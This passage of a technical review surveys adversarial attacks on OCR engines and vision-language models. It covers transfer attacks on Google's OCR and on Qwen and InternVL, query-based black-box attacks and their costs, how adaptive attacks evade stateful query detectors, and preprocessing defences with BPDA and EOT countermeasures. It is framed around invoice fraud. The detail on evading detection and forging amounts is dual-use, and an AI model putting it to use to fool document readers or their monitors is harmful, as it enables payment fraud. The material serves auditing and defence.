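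Their method, dispersion reduction, works on a feature map, the grid of numbers that a layer produces from the image. The attack looks for an image that solves

minimise σ(Fₖ(x′)), subject to max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε,

where Fₖ is the feature map at layer k and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose four neighbouring values in the map are 0, 4, 0 and 4, because the layer responds to the strokes of a letter and not to the gaps. After the attack they might be 1.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The average is still 2, but the difference between stroke and gap has shrunk from 4 to 1, and the later layers have much less to work with. The objective contains neither a text nor a label, so the attacker doesn't have to know what task the hidden model performs.

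The choice of layer affects how well the attack transfers. When Jia and colleagues flattened a middle layer of VGG-16, the accuracy of another image classifier, Inception-v3, fell to 28.7%, compared with 52.5% for an early layer and 35.5% for a late one. They then used the middle layers, with ε = 16, to attack 100 images from COCO-Text, a collection of photographs that contain text, and submitted the finished images to Google Cloud Vision without using its output to improve them.

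The comparison included two established methods for pushing a classifier away from the correct label. Momentum FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps and carries part of each gradient over to the next step. The diverse-inputs method also applies random transformations to the image during these steps.

| Surrogate | Attack | Words Google's OCR still read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | momentum FGSM | 15.9% |
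| VGG-16 | diverse inputs | 16.1% |
| VGG-16 | dispersion reduction | 4.1% |
| ResNet-152 | momentum FGSM | 17.4% |
| ResNet-152 | diverse inputs | 15.1% |
| ResNet-152 | dispersion reduction | 9.5% |

"Correctly" here means that the service returned the same word as it had for the unaltered photograph, ignoring case. The score before the attack is 100% by definition, even for words the service had misread. This is a reasonable way to measure disruption, but it doesn't show how accurate the service was before the attack.

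All six attacks left fewer than 18% of the words intact, so most of the damage occurred whichever method was used. Flattening the features accounts for only the last 6 to 12 percentage points. The table has no row for random noise of the same strength, so it's unclear how much of the damage common to all six required an attack. Text in photographs is often small or blurred, and even random pixel changes of up to 16 levels might make some of it unreadable to OCR. The results are good evidence that an attacker could make Google's OCR fail on such photographs in 2019, but weaker evidence that the failures came from features shared by the surrogates and the service.

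The attack was also untargeted, and it wasn't tested on scanned documents. Large, black type on white paper has far more contrast than a distant shop sign and would probably be harder to disrupt. The same perturbation would also be easier to see on white paper, which has no texture to hide a pixel that drops from 250 to 234. Google has changed its OCR model at least twice since 2019, so only a new test with a random-noise control could show whether 4.1% is close to the figure for the current service.

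### What transfers to commercial image classifiers

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger study of commercial services, but it covers image classification, not OCR. It tested four leading cloud platforms against 180 combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack, using 200 original images for each. With combinations chosen at random, the platforms misclassified 6% to 23% of the attacked images of objects.

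Jia and colleagues had also tested Google's image labels, and between 51% and 77% of them changed under attack. The scoring rules explain part of the difference between the two studies, and other factors, such as the strength of the perturbations, probably do too. Jia and colleagues counted an error whenever the top label differed from the one for the clean image. Mao and colleagues built a dictionary of equivalent labels for each platform by hand, so that "Team Sport" for a picture of a baseball did not count as an error. They also set a cut-off for each platform's confidence scores, because the platforms return several labels at once. OCR has a similar problem, because a test that compares strings exactly will count "1450.00" as an error for "1,450.00", although both are the same amount.

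The attacks that work best on a known model did not work best in the cloud. Single-step FGSM transferred better than multi-step PGD, and its misclassification rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Mao and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the original image probably transfers best. The later steps of a long optimisation may fit details specific to the surrogate. The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which leaves little margin for a model that differs slightly.

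Someone auditing an OCR system can infer little about the danger to a cloud service from a high white-box success rate. An auditor who tests only the most sophisticated attack can also underestimate that danger.

The choice of surrogate model mattered less than earlier laboratory work had suggested, and perturbations transferred at similar rates from all the architectures. Depth did have an effect, but perturbations made on VGG-16 transferred better to the cloud platforms than those made on either shallower or deeper versions of the same design.

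The total size of the perturbation, measured by its length as in the Tesseract attack, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.8 with the misclassification rate. Once the researchers had allowed for length, the largest change to any single pixel had almost no correlation with that rate. Two perturbations with ε = 8 can therefore pose very different risks, and a test report that gives only ε leaves out this difference. For example, changing all 12,000 pixels of a line image by 8 levels gives a length of 8 × √12,000, or about 876, while changing only 120 pixels by the same amount gives a length of about 88.

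Images that the surrogate had misclassified before the attack also transferred better than those it had classified correctly. If the same is true of OCR, faint or smudged scans are the easiest to attack, and operators are least likely to suspect an attack on them.

### Visible watermarks and background patterns

Noise that is hard to see in a photograph can be obvious on a white page. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, therefore hid the perturbation within the shape of a visible watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. Their targeted attack used the gradients of a Chinese-language recogniser with 5,989 characters, and they report that some of the resulting images also worked on Tesseract.

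Tests of watermark attacks need to distinguish between an engine returning the attacker's text and an engine only making a mistake, because ordinary watermarks also cause mistakes. Chen and colleagues later measured this effect by adding a grey watermark, with no adversarial changes, to images that the open-source engine Calamari-OCR had read with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.8% for text in Georgia, 75.3% in Times, 71.5% in Arial and 53.1% in Helvetica. For Courier, which has thin strokes, it fell to 6.6%, and about two thirds of the wrong readings had lost characters. Any transfer test with watermarks therefore needs a plain watermark as a control. It is much stronger evidence of transfer if the second engine returns the attacker's chosen word, because a plain watermark is very unlikely to produce that word by chance.

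When Chen and colleagues did add adversarial changes, Calamari-OCR output their chosen text every time. They needed less perturbation than on a white background because the watermark had already reduced the contrast between ink and paper. They also reversed the method by making the true text the target. With very small changes to the watermark, Calamari-OCR again read every image correctly. These results are for a known model and don't show that either kind of watermark would have the same effect on another engine.

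Deng and colleagues changed only the background behind the text, with the aim of protecting the text from being copied. A website that sells novels, for example, could use such a background to stop pirates from extracting the text from screenshots. The pattern is a small square tiled across the page, so it works for any page size and any text without further optimisation. They trained it on CRAFT, a text detector, so it attacks the stage that finds the text, not the recogniser. One part of the loss lowers the detector's estimate that each pixel belongs to text. Another makes the internal features of a page with text resemble those of the background alone.

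The pattern used for most tests measures 30 by 30 pixels and darkens the white background by 9% of the brightness range on average, or about 23 levels. It is visible as a grey texture, though the letters stay easy to read. Deng and colleagues then tried it on other detectors:

| Detector or engine | Recall compared with a plain background | Precision compared with a plain background |
|---|---|---|
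| CRAFT (the known model) | 3% | 75% |
| EasyOCR | 37% | 37% |
| PSENet | 55% | 79% |
| DBNet | 83% | 23% |

For a fifth detector, PAN++, the paper gives a relative recall of 38% in one place and 8% in another. Precision is the share of detected areas that contain text. DBNet still found most of the text, and its main failure was reporting many areas of background as text. EasyOCR's detector is based on CRAFT, but the pattern was much less effective on it than on CRAFT itself. A shared design helps the attacker, but differences in training and processing still make the attack less effective.

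Darkness alone doesn't explain the effect on CRAFT. A 10-by-10-pixel tile with the same average darkness left recall at 57.1% of its normal level, compared with 3.9% for the 30-by-30 tile. This comparison covers only CRAFT, the known model, so some of the effect on the other detectors could still come from the busy background behind the text.

Deng and colleagues also submitted pages to the commercial OCR services of Aliyun and Baidu. Both services located most of the characters correctly but made many spelling errors, and Baidu's also detected text in many blank areas. The paper gives examples of these failures but no rates. The examples suggest that a pattern made on one open detector can disturb a commercial service but falls well short of hiding the text from it. For a company that processes invoices, the effect would be more like a bad scan than a forged amount.

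### Transfer between vision-language models

WASP, the watermark attack by Han and colleagues, has better controls than the earlier work. The default watermark repeats the word "confidential" diagonally across the page and covers about 8% of it. Within the watermark's strokes, the attack can change a pixel by up to half the brightness range. Fifteen volunteers nevertheless judged the original text fully readable in nearly 98% of their ratings of attacked pages, compared with 98.4% for pages with an ordinary watermark.

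WASP doesn't need to know what question the user will ask. A vision-language model first converts the page into visual tokens, lists of numbers that describe parts of the image, and passes them to its language component. The attack makes each token point in a different direction from the corresponding token of the clean page. For token i, the loss is

ℓᵢ = max(0, cos(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)),

where zᵢ is the clean token and z′ᵢ the attacked one. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A simple average of this loss could leave a small region intact, and that region might contain the answer. The researchers therefore divided the tokens into groups and gave more weight to the groups that the attack had disrupted least. With their settings, a group with an average loss of 0.8 has about 400 times the weight of one with 0.2.

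Random changes of about the same size inside the same strokes had almost no effect beyond that of the watermark itself. On Qwen2.5-VL, where the attack made almost 97% of the correct answers wrong, an ordinary watermark did so for 4.01% and random changes for 5.21%. On InternVL2.5, the figures were 8.90% and 8.29%, compared with about 72% for the attack. This rules out the simple explanation that the models just can't read through a watermark, which the earlier studies of transfer leave partly open. But these controls belong to the white-box test. For transfer, Han and colleagues compared the attack only with an ordinary watermark, on 200 pages with 894 questions:

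| Model used to make the watermark | Model that read the page | Wrong answers with ordinary watermark | Wrong answers with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 8 billion parameters | InternVL, 2 billion | 12.06% | 50.07% |
| LLaVA with Mistral | LLaVA with Vicuna | 24.17% | 66.28% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | 6.06% | 17.09% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | InternVL, 8 billion | 9.46% | 12.29% |
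| InternVL, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 5.20% | 11.35% |

Mistral and Vicuna are the language components of two versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Since WASP attacks the visual tokens, replacing the language component offers little protection if the vision tower, which produces those tokens, stays similar. The two InternVL models use the same vision tower architecture but with different parameters. On the smaller model, the attack still caused four times as many errors as an ordinary watermark.

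A shared architecture didn't always make the attack transfer well, though. The two Qwen models also have matching vision towers, but the attack added only 11 percentage points between them. Between Qwen and InternVL, it added 3 points in one direction and 6 in the other. Two products with different names may contain closely related vision towers, which matters when choosing a second model to check the first.

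The watermark's position can also affect the two model families differently. When Han and colleagues placed it mostly in the empty parts of the page, it still made 99.05% of Qwen's correct answers wrong, but only 21.62% of InternVL's. They suggest this is because Qwen combines information from across the whole page, while InternVL processes separate tiles. A watermark that works in empty areas on one service may therefore need to overlap the text on another.

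A perturbation may also fail to carry over if it mainly disrupts layout detection, because an engine that finds text regions by another method might read the same page almost perfectly. MinerU2.5, a document parser, first works out the layout of a page and then reads each region. On a sample of 200 pages, the attack raised its text edit distance (0 for a perfect transcription, 1 for a useless one) to 0.847. When the researchers kept the attacked pixels but supplied the layout from the clean page, the distance fell to 0.072, close to the normal level, so most of the errors came from the disrupted layout.

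All the models in these tests are open and can be downloaded by an attacker, so the results do not establish a success rate for a closed commercial model, whose vision tower may or may not resemble an open one. If a provider builds its service on a published vision tower, the InternVL and LLaVA results are the relevant warning. If it trains its own, the small gains between Qwen and InternVL are probably a better guide. A customer usually can't tell which case applies without asking the provider. Computing time is a lesser obstacle for the attacker, since making one attacked page took about 17 minutes on Qwen and 8 on InternVL.

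### Any wrong text or a chosen one

The evidence is enough to treat transfer as a real risk for untargeted attacks. Google's OCR lost most of the words in attacked photographs, and Aliyun and Baidu made errors on patterned pages, but both results lack the controls needed to show how much the attack itself contributed. The attacker can also tolerate many failures, because preparing an image on a surrogate model leaves no trace at the service. How often such an attack would succeed on clean scans at a current cloud service is unknown, and keeping the perturbation small enough to be invisible on white paper makes success less likely.

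Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer. An untargeted attacker can use any error in "Total 1,450.00". With about 110 characters in the alphabet, there are more than 1,500 ways to get exactly one of the line's 14 characters wrong, and only one of them gives "Total 1,950.00". The attacker also needs the other 13 characters to stay correct on a model whose response to the perturbation is unknown. In the earlier example, where the surrogate and the hidden model agreed on 55% of the pixels, the loss rose by a tenth of the intended amount. That may be enough to make the engine misread the text, but it gives the attacker little control over what the engine outputs instead.

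Classification services sometimes return the attacker's label. In the study by Mao and colleagues, the platforms gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate for 3% to 10% of the images. This contradicts earlier work that found almost no targeted transfer, and is a reason not to call such attacks impossible. But an attack on a classifier only has to match one label, and the researchers accepted any equivalent one, whereas an attack on a payment system must produce an exact string. Song and Shmatikov left targeted transfer between OCR engines as an open question, and neither of the commercial OCR tests described here, on Google's service in 2019 and on Aliyun's and Baidu's in 2023, was designed to produce a chosen text.

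Transferred errors can still harm payments. There are 54 ways to misread a single digit in "1,450.00", and 44 of them make the amount larger, though they are not equally likely and 18 of the 44 add less than one unit of currency. A supplier who profits from any overpayment doesn't need to choose the digit in advance. With an account at the same OCR service, the supplier could also test several prepared invoices and send the customer one that is read with a higher total.

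## Attacks that use only the service's answers, and limits on them

An attacker who can't calculate a cloud model's gradients can estimate them by sending the service slightly different versions of an image and comparing the answers. Unlike an attacker who relies on a surrogate model, this attacker knows whether the finished image works before using it. The drawback is that the attack needs many queries (calls to the service with one image each). The number depends mainly on how much information each answer contains.

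### What each kind of answer reveals

An attacker learns the most when the service returns a score for every possible output. If a classifier with 1,000 labels returns all 1,000 probabilities, the attacker can see that a pixel change has raised the target label's probability from 0.0010 to 0.0011, long before that label wins. If the service returns scores only for the few most likely labels, the attacker cannot see the target label's score while it is outside that group. If the service returns only the winning label, the answer stays the same until a different label wins.

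Some OCR services return only a string. Sun and colleagues argue that a string is even less informative than a label, because labels come from a known, finite set. That is debatable for an untargeted attack, since the string returned for a page of 2,000 characters can change in many places. But an attacker who wants to alter one amount on the page learns little from changes elsewhere.

Cloud OCR services usually return a confidence score only for the reading the engine chose. An attacker who wants any misreading of "1,450.00" can watch the score for that correct reading fall, but one who wants the engine to read "1,950.00" sees no score for that value until the engine returns it.

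### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time, with one query for a slightly higher value and one for a slightly lower value. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a single gradient then takes 536,406 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, changed all the values at once in random directions:

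ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [L(x′ + h·uᵢ) − L(x′ − h·uᵢ)] / (2h) · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction with one number for every pixel value, h sets the size of the trial change, and q is the number of directions. Each direction requires two queries, so one estimate takes 2q queries regardless of image size.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a true gradient of (3, 1), which the attacker doesn't know. Along the direction (1, 1), the loss changes at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, and multiplying the direction by this rate gives (4, 4). Along (1, −1), the rate is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (2, −2). The average of these two vectors is (3, 1), the true gradient.

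Real images have far more pixels than the attacker has directions, so the estimate is rough. In the earlier linear example, a 12,000-pixel line image, 25 pairs of queries would give the right sign for only about 52% of the pixels. Moving every pixel by 8 levels according to this estimate would still raise the loss by about 0.35, roughly four times the typical effect of random noise. The advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so doubling the advantage takes four times as many queries. The attacker uses the estimate in place of the true gradient in PGD and makes a new estimate at every step.

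When the classifier returned all its scores, this targeted attack succeeded on more than 99% of images. It took an average of 4,910 queries on a classifier for tiny images and 24,780 on one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the classifier returned scores for only the top ten labels, the attack averaged 104,342 queries on ImageNet and succeeded 95.5% of the time.

The revised version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), separates the kinds of feedback more clearly. All the tests used ImageNet photographs and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. When the attacker saw all the scores, the median attack took 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, the median was 49,624 queries and 93.6% of attacks succeeded. In that case the target label's score is visible only while that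 label is at the top, so the attacker started from a photograph of the target object and gradually moved it towards the original photograph.

Without scores, the median rose to 2.7 million queries, and 90% of attacks succeeded. To replace the missing score, the researchers added random noise to copies of the image and counted how many kept the target label. If 45 of 50 noisy copies keep it, the image is probably further from the point where the label changes than if only 30 do. This count gives a graded measure from yes-or-no answers, but each value takes 50 queries instead of one.

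Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision. They made the service label a photograph of skiers as "dog" with a score of 91%, and in the 2017 version they also removed the gun-related labels from a photograph of a rifle. The budget was about 26 levels, twice that of the other tests. This was early evidence that an attacker could get a chosen answer from a commercial service that revealed only some of its scores. But the task was image labelling, not OCR, and the papers give no query count for this attack. All the counts above come from models the researchers ran themselves.

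### Flipping pixels in black-and-white images

Binarisation removes most faint perturbations, but an attacker can search directly for changes to a black-and-white image. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes a combinatorial attack, which searches for a set of pixels to change instead of following a gradient. The attack flips single pixels and keeps the flips that most lower the engine's confidence in the correct text.

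The attack considered only pixels on the edges of strokes, where an extra dot looks like ordinary roughness. To save queries, it first tried the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and pixels that had mattered in the previous round. Each flip changes a pixel by the full 255 levels, so the budget is the number of flipped pixels, not ε.

Flipping a single pixel made Tesseract 4.1.1 misread about half of 100 four-letter words as other words. The test counted a misreading only if the new word was in an English dictionary, so a spelling check would not have caught these errors.

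Balkanski and colleagues also licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. The software uses separate models to read the amount in digits and in words, and flags the cheque if the two readings differ. The attack made both models return the same wrong amount on 19 of 111 cheques. In one case, both read $401 as $701, each with at least 80% confidence.

In roughly three quarters of the successful attacks, both models gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. On images 1,000 pixels wide, these attacks flipped an average of 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, and took an average of 1,615 queries for the digits and 8,757 for the words. These averages leave out the 92 cheques on which the attack failed, so an attacker would need more queries than this for each forged cheque.

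This result is more relevant to invoice processing than the attack on Google's image labels, because the software returned a false amount of money. But the cheque software also gave scores for several likely amounts, whereas the cloud OCR services described earlier do not. The researchers also altered image files rather than printed cheques.

Two years later, Bayram and Barner (2022) proposed another combinatorial attack on binary images in *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*. They tested it on three classification networks with two data sets, not on a complete OCR engine, so the results are weaker evidence about OCR than those on Tesseract and the cheque software.

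### When the answer is only a string

Many small pixel changes don't alter the returned string. The two-frame recogniser in the earlier CTC example gave "a" a probability of 0.42 and "e" 0.34. Suppose a trial change moves 0.01 of probability from "a" to "e" in the first frame. An attacker who can see the scores would find that "a" had fallen to 0.412 and know that the change helps, but an attacker who gets only the string would see "a" both times. If the service returns the same string for both images in a pair, their difference in the formula is zero, and the attacker has used two queries without learning in which direction to change the pixels.

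A larger trial change is more likely to alter the text, but it measures the model's response further from the current image, where the gradient may be different. Very small trial changes are also useless because an ordinary 8-bit image file rounds most of them away. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, used a trial size of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of a brightness level.

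In August 2026, Sun and colleagues reported a pilot of a string-only attack on DeepSeek-OCR. They turned the string into a number by measuring its similarity to another string:

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

M is the total length of the matching passages, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two strings. The similarity ρ ranges from 0 for strings with nothing in common to 1 for identical strings. "Total 1,450.00" and "Total 1,950.00" have 13 matching characters, so ρ = 26/28, or 0.93. On a page of 2,000 characters, the same error leaves ρ at 0.9995.

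In the untargeted attack, the loss to minimise is ρ, the similarity between the service's output and the text from the clean page. In the targeted attack, the loss is 1 − ρ, where ρ is instead the output's similarity to the attacker's text. If the attacker wants to change one digit on a page of 2,000 characters, this loss starts at 0.0005, and almost any other change to the output raises it.

The pilot used ε = 8/255, with four random directions per step and up to 20 steps. Each step needed a pair of queries for each direction and one more to check the new image. With one query for the clean page, the maximum was 1 + (2×4 + 1)×20 = 181 queries per page.

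An untargeted attack counted as successful if ρ fell to 0.05 or below and the output wasn't empty. None of the nine English pages completed in the pilot reached that threshold. The targeted attacks on Chinese pages didn't change the output.

An attack counted as successful only if almost all the text disappeared, so a page on which every amount was wrong would still count as a failed attack. The result of 0 out of 9 therefore doesn't mean that the model read the pages correctly, and nine pages are too few for a reliable rate. The attack also used only 181 queries, less than 2% of the median that Ilyas and colleagues needed with all the scores. In the linear example, a step based on four pairs has only about one and a half times the typical effect of random noise, even if the attacker can measure the loss exactly.

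The most extreme failure was on a demonstration page outside the formal sample. The output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and ρ fell to 0.0571, just short of the threshold. Some of this fall comes from length alone, because ρ could not have been higher than 0.44 even if the long output had contained the entire original text. On another demonstration page, the attackers' chosen phrase never appeared, but the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters.

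These pages show that a visually similar image can cause a severe failure, but they don't show that the optimisation caused it. The researchers had not yet compared the attack with random noise, blurring or JPEG compression, or run the model on the clean page ten times to see how much its output varies without an attack. They ran DeepSeek-OCR from its published weights, not as a live service, so the pilot gives no success rate for a commercial OCR service.

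### What the queries cost

According to Ilyas and colleagues, the image-moderation service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, after 2,500 free ones. The table applies that price to the query counts above, ignoring the free allowance:

| Attack | Queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 | Time at one query per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image label, all scores | 11,550 (median) | $28 | 3.2 hours |
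| Image label, top score only | 49,624 (median) | $119 | 14 hours |
| Image label, no scores | 2.7 million (median) | $6,480 | 31 days |
| Both amounts on a cheque | 10,372 (average, high-confidence successes) | $25 | 2.9 hours |
| Page of text, string only | 181 (maximum, no formal success) | $0.43 | 3 minutes |

This price is old and applies to image classification, not OCR. A current estimate should use the provider's official rate for the exact OCR feature, since providers may price plain text and invoice extraction differently. The cost is proportional to the price, so the figures double at $4.80.

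Price alone is a weak defence when the service reveals scores. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, called the cost of attacks with around 100,000 queries very high. But at $2.40 per 1,000, 104,342 queries cost about $250, less than the 500 a supplier would gain if the service read the amount as "1,950.00". Without scores, the image attack would cost more than the supplier would gain from many altered invoices.

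Goodman and Wei also showed that an untargeted attacker may not need to optimise the perturbation. They added ordinary visible noise to 100 photographs of cats. At suitable settings, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai mislabelled nearly all of them, and Amazon mislabelled about half. Microsoft's service had recognised only 58 of the unaltered cats, so noise explains only part of its failures. A query limit would not stop this kind of attack, although a person reviewing the image would see the noise.

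### Rate limits and coarser scores

A rate limit slows a long attack. If each account can process 1,000 pages a day, an attack with 49,624 queries takes about 50 days, and one with 2.7 million takes more than seven years. But an attacker with 20 accounts can finish the first in two and a half days and the second in about four and a half months. The limit also has to be high enough for honest customers, who may upload thousands of invoices at the end of a month.

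A company that rents OCR from a cloud provider can limit uploads through its own portal, but an attacker can still query the same provider through a separate account. Only the provider can see and limit those queries, so an auditor should ask what monitoring the provider does across accounts.

Removing or coarsening the scores makes each query less useful to the attacker. In the ImageNet tests, removing the top label's score raised the median number of queries needed from 49,624 to 2.7 million. Rounding has a milder effect. Rounding confidence scores of 0.9312 and 0.9308 to 0.93 hides the difference between them, but the attacker can try larger pixel changes until the rounded scores differ. No OCR experiment described here measured how much rounding helps.

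Customers also need the scores to decide which readings a person should check. A company can keep the scores for its own staff and tell the person who uploaded the invoice only whether it accepted the document. An attacker still gets some signal from this, because they can submit documents repeatedly and see which ones the company accepts.

### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Query-based attacks are conspicuous because they send hundreds or thousands of almost identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and searching it for such series. The paper also introduced the first attacks meant to evade this kind of detector. These attacks transform each image so that it no longer closely resembles the previous ones.

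*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is a faster version that doesn't need to store or compare whole images. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window along the values and calculates a hash at each position. A hash is a short code that reveals almost nothing about the original values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values gives 3,053 hashes. Blacklight keeps 50 of these as the image's fingerprint and flags a new image if its fingerprint shares enough hashes with an earlier one.

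Changing a single value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 hashes. The attacker also can't easily predict which hashes Blacklight will keep, because the calculation includes a secret random value.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on classifiers for digits, traffic signs and objects. It detected most attacks after two to six queries, though one method averaged up to 40 queries before detection. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. They preferred rejecting queries to banning accounts, because an attacker can open new accounts and a mistaken ban harms an honest customer. Blacklight therefore compares queries from all accounts.

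The provider can't keep every fingerprint forever, so Li and colleagues suggest clearing the store every day or two. An attacker could wait for each reset before continuing, but Li and colleagues estimated that the fastest successful attack would then take about three years, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023).

Feng and colleagues found that an attacker can learn from a detector's rejections which images it classifies as similar, and then choose less similar queries instead of waiting. Their adaptive attacks raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on Blacklight and three other detectors, with query budgets the researchers considered practical. The researchers also tried several changes to the detectors, but the success rates stayed high.

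Detection still has some value despite this result. It stopped the standard attacks, so an attacker needs a method designed to evade it. Even partial detection can increase the resources an attack needs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites a detector that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. A provider can also use the query history to investigate a suspicious document later. But a provider that relies on detection to prevent fraud needs evidence that it works against adaptive attacks as well as standard ones.

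Documents pose a further problem because honest queries can also look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity-based detectors may flag harmless series such as stills from a security camera. Invoices are probably worse, because a supplier uses the same template every month and software often uploads the same scan again after a timeout. White paper also produces identical windows on unrelated pages. Li and colleagues had to enlarge the window from 20 to 50 values for images of digits because those images have large black backgrounds. Neither they nor Feng and colleagues tested a complete OCR engine, so the rate of false alarms on business documents is unknown.

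The same 2026 paper describes another warning sign, a series of queries for which the two most likely labels have almost equal probabilities. These images are close to the point where the answer changes, and attackers often search there. An OCR provider could look for the same pattern in its character probabilities, but a smudged "4" that resembles a "9" would also trigger the warning. The paper adds that an attacker whose queries have reached this point is probably already close to success.

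A detector that looks for series of queries can't catch an attacker who prepares the perturbation entirely on a surrogate model, because the service receives only one image. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on how the OCR engine reads that image.

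## Making one OCR model harder to fool

An operator can defend a single OCR engine by cleaning each image before it reaches the recogniser, or by training the recogniser to resist perturbations. Customers of a closed service can't retrain its model, but they can clean images before uploading them. The fastest defences take a fraction of a second per page, while a formal guarantee can take more than a million calls to the model.

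### Compression, blur, binarisation and resizing

JPEG compression divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each as a mixture of 64 patterns, from flat grey to a fine chequerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for fine patterns. If the step for one fine pattern is 50 and a perturbation gives that pattern a strength of 20 on blank paper, JPEG rounds it to 0 and the change disappears. The edge of a black stroke might give the same pattern a strength of 300, which survives the rounding.

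Rounding can also help the attacker. If the clean image has a strength of 24, a perturbation that adds 2 moves the rounded value from 0 to 50. Sun and colleagues warn that the largest pixel difference after compression can exceed ε, and rounding is one reason.

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average over a small window around it, such as 3×3 pixels. Like shrinking the page, it weakens changes that differ from pixel to pixel but preserves those that neighbouring pixels share.

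The same averaging damages small type. In 8-point type scanned at 150 dots per inch, a decimal point is roughly two pixels wide. Suppose its pixels have a value of 20 and the surrounding paper has a value of 250. At most four of the nine pixels in any window are ink, so the darkest pixel after blurring has a value of 148. If the engine then binarises the image at 128, the decimal point disappears and "1,450.00" becomes "1,45000".

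Binarisation removes most faint perturbations, but it also removes faint text. With a threshold of 128, print with a pixel value of 245 on white paper becomes white. A threshold that adapts to local brightness can preserve such print, but on blank paper it may turn a perturbation of a few levels into black specks. Binarisation also does not stop an attacker who flips pixels between black and white at the edges of strokes, as in the attack on cheque-reading software.

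Random resizing scales each page by an unpredictable factor, so the attacker doesn't know which pixels the engine will merge. If the factor ranges from 70% to 100%, text 15 pixels high can shrink to 10.5 pixels, which is below Microsoft's 12-pixel minimum. Random enlargement avoids this problem but averages away less of the perturbation.

These methods separate noise from text by how faint or fine it is, but some text is just as faint or fine. An operator should therefore measure how a method affects the reading of amounts and dates in clean documents before using it. Tables need particular attention because they degrade easily. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 systems on images with five kinds of degradation at three levels of severity, and found charts and tables much more fragile than document-like pages. Higher accuracy on clean images didn't necessarily mean greater robustness,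 so a service that reads ordinary scans well may still misread blurred or compressed ones.

There is little evidence that these methods stop attacks on OCR. Shrinking the page greatly weakened the watermark attack by Han and colleagues, but they recovered some of the effect by optimising the watermark at several scales. Speech recognition, which also turns a noisy signal into text, offers a more complete test. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) tested MP3 compression as a defence. It raised the word error rate on clean speech from 8% to 9%. A targeted attack still succeeded, but it needed noise about 3.5 times as strong, which was loud enough for a listener to notice. A comparable result for OCR would be an attack that still works but needs a perturbation visible to a person reading the page.

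### How attackers adapt to preprocessing

A gradient attack on an engine that binarises its images can fail even if a successful perturbation exists. Changing a pixel from 222 to 223, for example, leaves it white after binarisation. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction for changing the pixels.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) solves this problem for the attacker. Let P be the preprocessing step and z = P(x′) the image it produces. The attacker applies the real step when running the model, but uses the derivative of a similar, smooth function when calculating the gradient. The simplest choice is a function that leaves the image unchanged, which gives

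∇ₓ L(f(P(x′)), t) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), t), calculated at z = P(x′).

With BPDA, if a darker pixel in the binarised image would raise the loss, the attacker darkens the same pixel in the original. BPDA gives the attacker a usable direction but doesn't enlarge the perturbation budget, so binarisation still restricts the attack to pixels close to the threshold. If a defence only disrupts the gradient calculation, BPDA can defeat it completely.

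Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with random preprocessing. The attacker draws n random transformations r₁, …, rₙ and looks for a single perturbation that works on average:

maximise (1/n) Σⱼ L(f(rⱼ(x′)), t).

Suppose brightening a pixel by one level raises the loss by 3 at half of the image sizes and lowers it by 1 at the other half. The average change is +1, so the attacker brightens the pixel. Each step takes n gradient calculations instead of one. Olivier and Raj used n = 16 and the simplest form of BPDA.

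*TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier image defences that relied on randomness, and the accuracy of all three fell to nearly 0% under expectation over transformation (EOT). Randomness is therefore weak protection by itself if an attacker can average over it.

An attacker who estimates gradients from a service's outputs doesn't need BPDA, because each output already reflects the preprocessing. Random preprocessing makes those outputs noisier, so the attacker probably needs more queries. Sun and colleagues list random preprocessing among the defences they have yet to test on DeepSeek-OCR.

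### Purification with a trained model

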